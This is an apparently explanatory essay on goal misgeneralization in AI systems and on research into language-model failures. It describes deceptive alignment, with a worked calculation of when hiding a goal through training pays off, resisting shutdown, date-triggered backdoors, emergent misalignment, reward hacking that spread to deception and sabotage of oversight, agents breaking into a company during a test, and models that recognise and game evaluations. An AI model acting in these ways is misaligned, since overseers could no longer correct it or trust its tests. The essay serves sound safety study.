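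The danger therefore depends on whether wrong goals become less likely faster than they become more harmful. Suppose a better training method cuts the chance of a wrong goal from 10% to 1%. Expected harm halves if the harm from a wrong goal grows fivefold, but doubles if it grows twentyfold. Nobody has measured either trend well enough to say which case is more realistic, though researchers have begun to test whether stronger language models make more consistent errors.

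The other half of the premise, that lost skills matter less as systems improve, assumes that people keep using the systems for the same tasks, which they often don't. A system that is 99% reliable per step, as in the planning example, fails at about 10% of ten-step tasks. If developers raise its reliability to 99.9% and users respond by giving it hundred-step tasks, it still fails at about 10% of them, and each failure may spoil more work. So even though capability failures become rarer on any fixed task, the total harm from them doesn't necessarily fall.

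### Resisting correction and passing tests

People can limit the harm from either failure if they notice it and step in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how much this can help in a model where the person can give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals or switch it off. In the recommendation example, once revenue and quality had reached 7 and diversity and well-being had fallen to 1, the designers could replace the proxy with one for the two that fell, and the system would move back towards the best state.

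In the worst case even this isn't enough. A robot might destroy much of something valuable for a tiny gain in its proxy, so the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off at once. The two researchers therefore assume that the robot doesn't waste resources, that it changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in, and that each new proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time. They also note that the robot mustn't hinder the person from changing the proxy.

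In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik feared competent failures mainly because a sufficiently capable agent might hinder attempts to shut it down. He added that the agent could do this only if its capabilities were robust enough to work in situations where people try to shut it down. The CoinRun agent's capabilities are not that robust, and nothing in its game would let it learn that it can be switched off.

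Most claims of this kind need assumptions that the definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't include:

| Claim | What it assumes beyond the definition |
|---|---|
| The system passes tests that resemble its training | Nothing more |
| It keeps pursuing the wrong goal when people object | Skill at getting round objections, and no strong goal of deferring to people |
| It prevents people from switching it off | Knowledge that they might, the means to stop them, and a goal that being switched off would frustrate |
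| It behaves well in tests so that people will deploy it | Long-term goals, planning, knowledge of its own training, and an ability to tell tests from real use |

Tests that resemble training don't distinguish the two kinds of failure, because a system that will fail in either way does well before the shift. But a system that competently pursues the wrong goal may still look good after the shift, at least to someone who watches how smoothly it acts and doesn't check the result.

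*Goal Misgeneralization* gives an example of a system that resists correction without any plan against its overseers. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an assistant learns to arrange a woman's social life by booking restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call instead. The assistant reminds her how much she misses a restaurant's curry, then tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. It can do this without knowing anything about its own training, as long as it knows what she believes and how to change her mind. This example is hypothetical too, and it assumes the assistant has learned to put restaurant bookings ahead of her wishes.

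Hubinger and colleagues devoted a section of their report to what they called "deceptive alignment", in which a system deliberately behaves well in training to serve a different goal. In a shorter version of the argument, Ngo and colleagues consider a system that has a long-term goal its developers don't share and knows it is in training. They argue that it benefits from behaving well until training ends. Training will probably change its goal if it acts on that goal openly. Earning high reward instead makes training less likely to change the goal and people more likely to trust the system and deploy copies of it.

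How far ahead the system looks makes all the difference. Suppose that acting on its own goal is worth 1 to it per round, and that doing so during training brings it 1 once, after which training removes the goal. If it behaves well for ten rounds, it can act on its goal in every round from then on. Let γ be the factor by which it discounts each round of delay. Waiting is then worth

γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + … = γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ)

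With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth about 3.5, so the system waits. With γ = 0.5, waiting is worth about 0.002, so the system takes its reward at once, and training corrects it. These hypothetical figures illustrate why a short-sighted system with a wrong goal may be easy to correct, while a far-sighted one may learn to hide the same goal.

Experiments support some of these assumptions. Ngo and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as its own design and training. It could also tell every time whether a news article was too recent to be in its original training data. It is easier for a model to recognise that an article is new than to know whether it is being tested, and the researchers said they had tested only the former. Ngo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to behave well or badly depending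 on the date in the prompt. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived later safety training. This is evidence that such behaviour can last once a model has it, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it, because the researchers trained the models to behave that way deliberately.

Hubinger and colleagues focus on mesa-optimizers because they expect systems that search internally to pursue their objectives coherently, though they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. If search is unnecessary, the danger extends to systems like the sphere agent, and if it is insufficient, even a system that searches may not pursue any goal consistently.

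### Harmless goals and worst cases

Most known examples of goal misgeneralization are harmless. Gopher asked an unnecessary question before doing a sum. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it then meets blue doors and other red objects, it may go to the red objects instead. The agent would be pursuing the wrong goal competently, but reaching a red object does no harm. A goal picked at random from all those that fit a system's training might easily be just as harmless.

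Ngo and colleagues would answer that goals become dangerous when they are broad in scope, meaning that they apply over long periods, on a large scale or in unprecedented situations. Many such goals are easier to achieve with more money, more influence and no interruptions. They cite a formal counterpart to this argument, in which Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, the best policies for most reward functions tend to move towards states from which an agent can do well by many different standards. Even an agent with a narrow goal has to survive until it finishes, so the danger depends on how much the agent needs and for how long. An agent whose only goal is to fetch coffee needs to keep running for just a few minutes. Ngo and colleagues state as an assumption that ordinary training produces goals with a much broader scope.

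A small error in a goal can have a large effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case where an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final one that brings a large reward *M*. After reaching the final goal, it has to spend a very long time elsewhere before it can earn more. The designers' proxy reward differs from the true reward only in giving *M*/20 for being at the intermediate goal.

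Suppose *M* is 100 and the agent can reach the final goal once every 1,000 steps. It would earn an average of 0.1 per step by doing so, but 5 per step by staying at the intermediate goal, so it never moves on. If the intermediate goal has no real value, the agent's designers get nothing. This resembles the agent that kept collecting useless keys, except that here the mistake is in the reward. One constructed example can't show how often slight errors have such effects, and the loss here is a missed benefit rather than a catastrophe.

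A system may also learn several goals at once, some of them intended. Ngo and colleagues accept that a system with good and bad goals might, with luck, behave acceptably because the good ones limit the effect of the bad ones, but they doubt this would last. For example, if a system has the goals of being honest and making as much money as possible, and its concept of honesty differs slightly from people's, a wide enough search for profitable plans will probably find some that are honest only by its own standard.

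The usual reply to the objection about harmless goals is that safety research should consider the worst case. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* tries to distinguish the situations in which that is reasonable. One is when something is optimizing against you. If ten clever people check proposals from an AI system that is trying to get something past them, they need to know whether any harmful proposal could escape their notice, because the system will be looking for one.

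That reason for worst-case reasoning applies only if the system is already working against its overseers. A wrong goal learned by accident has not been selected for the harm it does, and its likely effects may be much milder than its worst ones. Anyone who gives this reason therefore has to assume much of what the claim about deception was supposed to show.

*My research methodology* gives a different reason that doesn't depend on that assumption. Many proposed safety methods work only if neural networks happen to generalize in convenient ways. The essay aims for methods that would prevent a system from strategically deceiving people and resisting correction however networks turn out to generalize, and it rejects a method if there is any plausible story in which it fails. A researcher can use this standard to choose problems and judge solutions while thinking that most of the stories are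 unlikely.

### Research priorities and the probability of harm

Researchers have good reason to record the two failures separately. A method that restores a lost skill may leave a wrong goal unchanged, and a skilled system with a wrong goal can cause outcomes that a system that had lost its skill would almost never reach. Both points hold even if competent failures are rare. If one failure in a thousand were competent but did ten thousand times as much damage as each of the others, it would account for about 90% of the total harm. If it did only ten times as much damage, it would account for about 1%.

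No one has good estimates for either number, and the examples collected so far can't supply them. *Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges that many of its examples were designed to show the problem, so they provide little evidence of how likely it is. The theorem about incomplete proxies shows what unlimited optimization would do under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Documented cases like those Raji and colleagues collected are more relevant to which failure has hurt more people so far, and they clearly show damage from systems that didn't work.

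Time and money spent on one failure also can't be spent on the other. Raji and colleagues complain that lawmakers and ethicists debate whether systems have the right values without first asking whether they work. A regulator deciding whether to allow a benefits algorithm should probably start with its error rates and whether there is a working appeals process. A research group choosing a problem for the next ten years can give more weight to failures that would be hard to reverse and that few others study.

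To better estimate the probability, Shah and colleagues suggest listing features that stayed fixed throughout a system's training, changing them one at a time in tests, and counting how many changes lead to competent pursuit of the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the coin's position would be one such feature. For a system in wide use, the list would be long and would have to include things nobody thought of as features during training, such as the absence of a pandemic.

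## How do language-model agents fail in unfamiliar situations?

Most of the agents discussed so far played simple games. Language models can now write software and use other programs to carry out long tasks, so they are skilled enough to pursue a wrong goal competently, and researchers have begun to measure how they fail. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how much of these models' error comes from consistently doing the wrong thing and how much from inconsistency. They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

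### One question, asked ten times

Hägele and colleagues put the same question to the same model many times. For multiple-choice tests of knowledge, they varied the worked examples in the prompt as well as the random choices a model makes as it writes. They then split the model's error into two parts. Bias is the error of the average answer, and variance is how far individual answers scatter around that average:

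error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average. For a set of questions, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The squared distance from the correct answer is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. If a model answers B nine times out of ten and A once, its average error is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Its average answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0), so its squared bias is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, and the remaining 0.18 is variance.

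| Answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A once, B nine times | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| A once; B, C and D three times each | 1.80 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| A seven times, B three times | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

These figures are calculated from the definition, not measured. Hägele and colleagues based their main multiple-choice results on a logarithmic version of the measure, but found similar patterns with the version used here.

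The models in the top two rows have the same accuracy, but the measure distinguishes the one that keeps choosing B from the one whose answers are scattered. The measure works less well for the model in the bottom row. That model's only mistake is to answer B, yet it scores 0.70, because a model with only one kind of wrong answer gets a score equal to its accuracy. A model that competently pursued the same wrong goal in three attempts out of ten, and the intended goal in the other seven, would therefore count as mostly incoherent.

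### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The models answered questions from GPQA (scientific reasoning), MMLU (general knowledge), and a set about safety, which included whether a model would accept changes to its training objective. They also worked as agents on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, where the researchers measured error as the share of automatic checks that a model's code failed. A check that the code fails every time adds only bias, while one it fails occasionally adds mostly variance. The researchers collected about 30 or more attempts at each question or problem.

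Variance generally made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, though the detailed results for the safety questions leave out the sets without a noticeable trend. Difficulty might explain the pattern, since models tend to reason for longer on harder questions. To check this, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same GPQA question or software problem. Variance's share of the error was substantially higher in the longer attempts, although the two groups were similarly accurate. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy improved and variance's share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

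The effect of model size on error consistency depended on question difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not become more inconsistent on the hardest questions.

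In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers took this to mean that the networks learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably over many steps.

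They also tested averaging as a remedy. Averaging *E* of o4-mini's attempts at each question reduced variance in proportion to 1/*E* but hardly changed bias. For the model in the middle row of the table, averaging eight attempts would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.09 but leave the squared bias at 1.08. Averaging therefore reduces inconsistency but not consistent error. It is also impractical for many agents, because they can't take an action in the world eight times and average the results.

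Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. They argue that this makes research on faulty training objectives relatively more important.

### Ignorance or a wrong goal?

A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may simply have learned a false fact. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a tendency to pursue something else. The smallest networks in the optimizer experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path, and nothing suggests they were pursuing a different target.

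High variance isn't a reliable sign of lost skill either. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to act unpredictably, so a perfect player would look inconsistent.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied to RobertM that he was confused by the distinction between ability and propensity, and asked whether RobertM meant intention. He also argued that simple measurements across models of different sizes predict the behavior of very capable systems better than thought experiments do. This is a good reason to measure bias, but a reliable trend in bias could still combine ignorance with wrong goals. The tuning test from *Goal Misgeneralization* could help separate the two. If a rewritten prompt or a little more training corrected a consistent error, the model probably had the knowledge already.

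Hägele and colleagues divide bias differently, into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. Reward misspecification belongs to the second gap, which they believed was small in their tasks. Goal misgeneralization and ignorance would both belong to the first.

The choice of tasks limits the result at least as much as the measure does. Science questions and software problems may hide wrong goals, as the original CoinRun levels did, because the goal of being correct and the goal of pleasing the grader usually favor the same answer.

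Another commenter defended the study's relevance, arguing that if models' skills carry over to new situations better than their goals do, their failures should be consistent, like those of the CoinRun agent. Inconsistent failures would then be evidence against that hypothesis. This seems right in principle, but the evidence would be much stronger if it came from tasks where the two goals called for different actions.

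RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about systems that deliberately deceive people. Sohl-Dickstein said such deception would show up as bias, because the system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. In a reply to a different commenter, RobertM wrote that deceptive systems look friendly while someone is measuring them. Both claims can be true, since a deceptive system would have a large bias in real use and little or none in a test it recognized.

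The evidence on model size is weaker than the evidence on length. Sohl-Dickstein wrote that intelligence and inconsistency increased together in two of the three settings the paper compares, the optimizer experiment and a survey. In the survey, five people ranked 60 entities by intelligence, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions, and six other people ranked them by coherence. The survey measured only the opinions of these 11 people, so it doesn't show how larger models fail.

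According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the result on length may arise because a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one can. The scatter would then be a property of the questions rather than of the models. The correlation could still be true, and it would still matter to someone who relied on the answers, but extrapolating from these questions to other tasks would be riskier.

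In response to such criticism, one of the researchers agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for very capable systems, and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the hastily written summary that Hägele and colleagues had published on an Anthropic blog in February 2026, and they revised it. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, uses "incoherence" where the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

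A more constructive response, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes experiments to find out why an agent failed. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, so researchers could repeat the instruction just before the decision and see whether the error disappears. It may also fail to seek information it needs, which researchers could test by prompting it to ask for more before it acts. The post would attribute any remaining failures to the agent's values, but some could come from ignorance, so researchers would also need to check what the agent knows. The post predicts that lost instructions explain most of the inconsistency, but doesn't test this.

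### When skill survives and aims change

In other experiments, language models still write fluently and helpfully but towards different ends. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't appear in their controls, where they trained models on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it.

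In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it beyond code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong replies. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each kind of reply and asked them 44 questions that might bring out misaligned behaviour. Training on wrong advice in any field made the model broadly misaligned, but training on correct advice didn't. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

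The model understood the request and gave relevant ideas, so this isn't a capability failure in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues also found the effect in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the effect doesn't depend on fine-tuning removing the model's habit of refusing.

They found it again when they trained o3-mini with reinforcement learning, where the model saw no examples of bad answers and received only a score that rewarded inaccurate ones. As training went on, the model grew more misaligned, but its answers also made less sense. For their comparison, the researchers therefore chose the latest version of each model that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time and passed a looser test of coherence. Training had evidently damaged both the models' aims and their skills, and this choice limited how much of the damage to skills appeared in the results.

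### Scoring coherence and alignment separately

Researchers who study emergent misalignment routinely measure both dimensions that Mikulik distinguished in *2-D Robustness*. They commonly have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 on both coherence and alignment. An answer counts as emergent misalignment if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment, which excludes garbled answers even if they sound sinister.

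*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misalignment, applied these cutoffs to models trained on two harmless datasets, one expressing aesthetic preferences and the other scatological ones. Each model answered eight questions 150 times each, giving 1,200 answers per model. The researchers reported how many answers were coherent and how many of those were misaligned. The other figures below are calculated from theirs by subtraction.

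| Answers out of 1,200 | Aesthetic preferences | Scatological preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted as coherent | 282 | 161 |
| Coherent and misaligned | 54 | 47 |
| Coherent and not misaligned | 864 | 992 |

This is close to a direct count of the two failures. Answers that missed the coherence cutoff outnumbered coherent, misaligned ones by about five to one in the first model and more than three to one in the second. But a coherence score only measures whether an answer makes sense, so it is a poor guide to whether a model can still do a difficult task. The questions also came from research on misalignment, so they don't represent ordinary use.

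Wang and colleagues' scores don't allow a similar comparison of how common each failure is. When a model gave an incoherent answer, the researchers generated another one, so their main measure excludes incoherent answers by design. This makes sense for studying how aims change.

The rates also vary widely between studies. In *Position*, 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers were misaligned, and the paper cites a rate of 4.01% from earlier work on models trained on insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which used 168 questions with eight answers to each, models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. Because the studies used different questions and training data, these percentages can't show that one kind of data is more harmful than another. The low rates after training on harmless data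 suggest that a few percent of misaligned answers is weak evidence of anything specific to malicious training.

These results are compatible with *The Hot Mess of AI* because the two lines of research define "coherence" differently. Hägele and colleagues call a model coherent if it makes the same error from one attempt to the next. Research on emergent misalignment calls a single answer coherent if it makes sense. A model can be coherent in only the second sense if it plans a bank robbery sensibly in one attempt and recommends freelance work in the next.

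Suppose we classify each answer as either acceptable or misaligned, and 27% of a model's answers are misaligned. If the rate is the same for every question, the model's error-incoherence is 0.73. If the model always gives misaligned answers to 27% of the questions and never to the rest, its error-incoherence is 0. The average rate is the same in both cases, but someone could predict which questions will get misaligned answers only in the second. Researchers who already have several answers to each question could calculate which case the model is closer to.

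### Looking for the cause inside the model

Hadshar stressed that the evidence for wrong goals was purely behavioural. Wang and colleagues went further by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most on their test questions, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's answers changed.

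Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The most influential was one the researchers called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Consistent with this, models trained to give bad advice sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or another character unlike ChatGPT.

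This is better evidence of an internal cause than behaviour alone. But a persona isn't necessarily a goal. A model that imitates a villain may suggest crimes, insult people and praise dictators without working towards any particular outcome. Imitation could also explain why the model's behaviour is broad but inconsistent, because it may take on the character in one answer and drop it in the next.

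Wang and colleagues also reversed the change quickly. A model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code showed no misalignment after further training on about 200 harmless examples. By the tuning test in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the model had kept the ability to behave as intended.

### Is this goal misgeneralization?

Goal misgeneralization requires correct training feedback, but in most of these experiments researchers deliberately made the feedback wrong. That is reward misspecification, judged by what a developer would want from an assistant, but it explains only part of the result. The training on car maintenance rewarded bad advice about cars and never rewarded suggesting a bank robbery. The faulty feedback explains the bad car advice, but the spread of bad advice to other subjects depends on how the model generalized.

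The models trained on harmless preferences come closer to the definition, because nothing in their feedback was obviously wrong, but they don't fit it well either. About 95% of their coherent answers weren't misaligned, so a goal of harming people doesn't explain their behaviour better than a goal of helping people does.

Mistakes in real training are a more realistic starting point than deliberately bad data. OpenAI researchers studied a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real programming tasks. They found no broad misalignment, but the model did deceive people and sabotage oversight more often. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat in this way went on to other kinds of misconduct. The cheating is reward misspecification because it earned reward, but the other misconduct must be due to generalization unless training rewarded it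 too.

Unwanted behaviour has also reached systems outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Such an attack takes skill, so it isn't a simple capability failure. But the agents' apparent purpose isn't enough to identify which kind of wrong goal was involved, because that also depends on what training had rewarded. The cause would be reward misspecification if training had rewarded agents for exploiting scoring systems, or goal misgeneralization if it had rewarded only legitimate solutions and the agents had still learned to pursue the score.

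### Has the focus of research moved?

Researchers now often ask what a language model tends to do as well as what it can do. Tests of what a model tends to do are called propensity evaluations. Examples include the questions that Betley and colleagues used and the 2023 safety questions in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

These tests partly make up for the lack of a standard measure of competent failure. Wang and colleagues took their 44 questions from Betley and colleagues' work, and the eight in *Position* come from there too. The results may still not be comparable, because Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of misalignment than Betley and colleagues and didn't count an answer as misaligned merely because the model expressed a wish for more power. What a model says it would do may also differ from what it does when it can use other programs.

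Studies like these show that mainstream researchers now study the question, but not that most research effort has moved to it. A better way to tell would be to count how many recent studies of distribution shift in language models test accuracy and how many test propensity.

Policy documents have begun to make a similar distinction. Under risks from malfunctions, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has one section on reliability and another on loss of control. This separates systems that work badly from systems that people can no longer control. The division isn't quite the same as the one between lost skills and wrong goals, since an unreliable system can have either problem.

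The report documents capability failures even in leading systems, which can still struggle to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors during long tasks. The difficulty recovering from errors fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become less consistent as tasks get longer.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that testing models before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They are concerned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Propensity evaluations may be even more vulnerable, because a model can hide a harmful tendency just by behaving well whenever it recognizes a test, which is also how a model without that tendency would behave. A model hiding a skill has to perform below its ability, and testers may be able to bring out the skill with more training or a better prompt.
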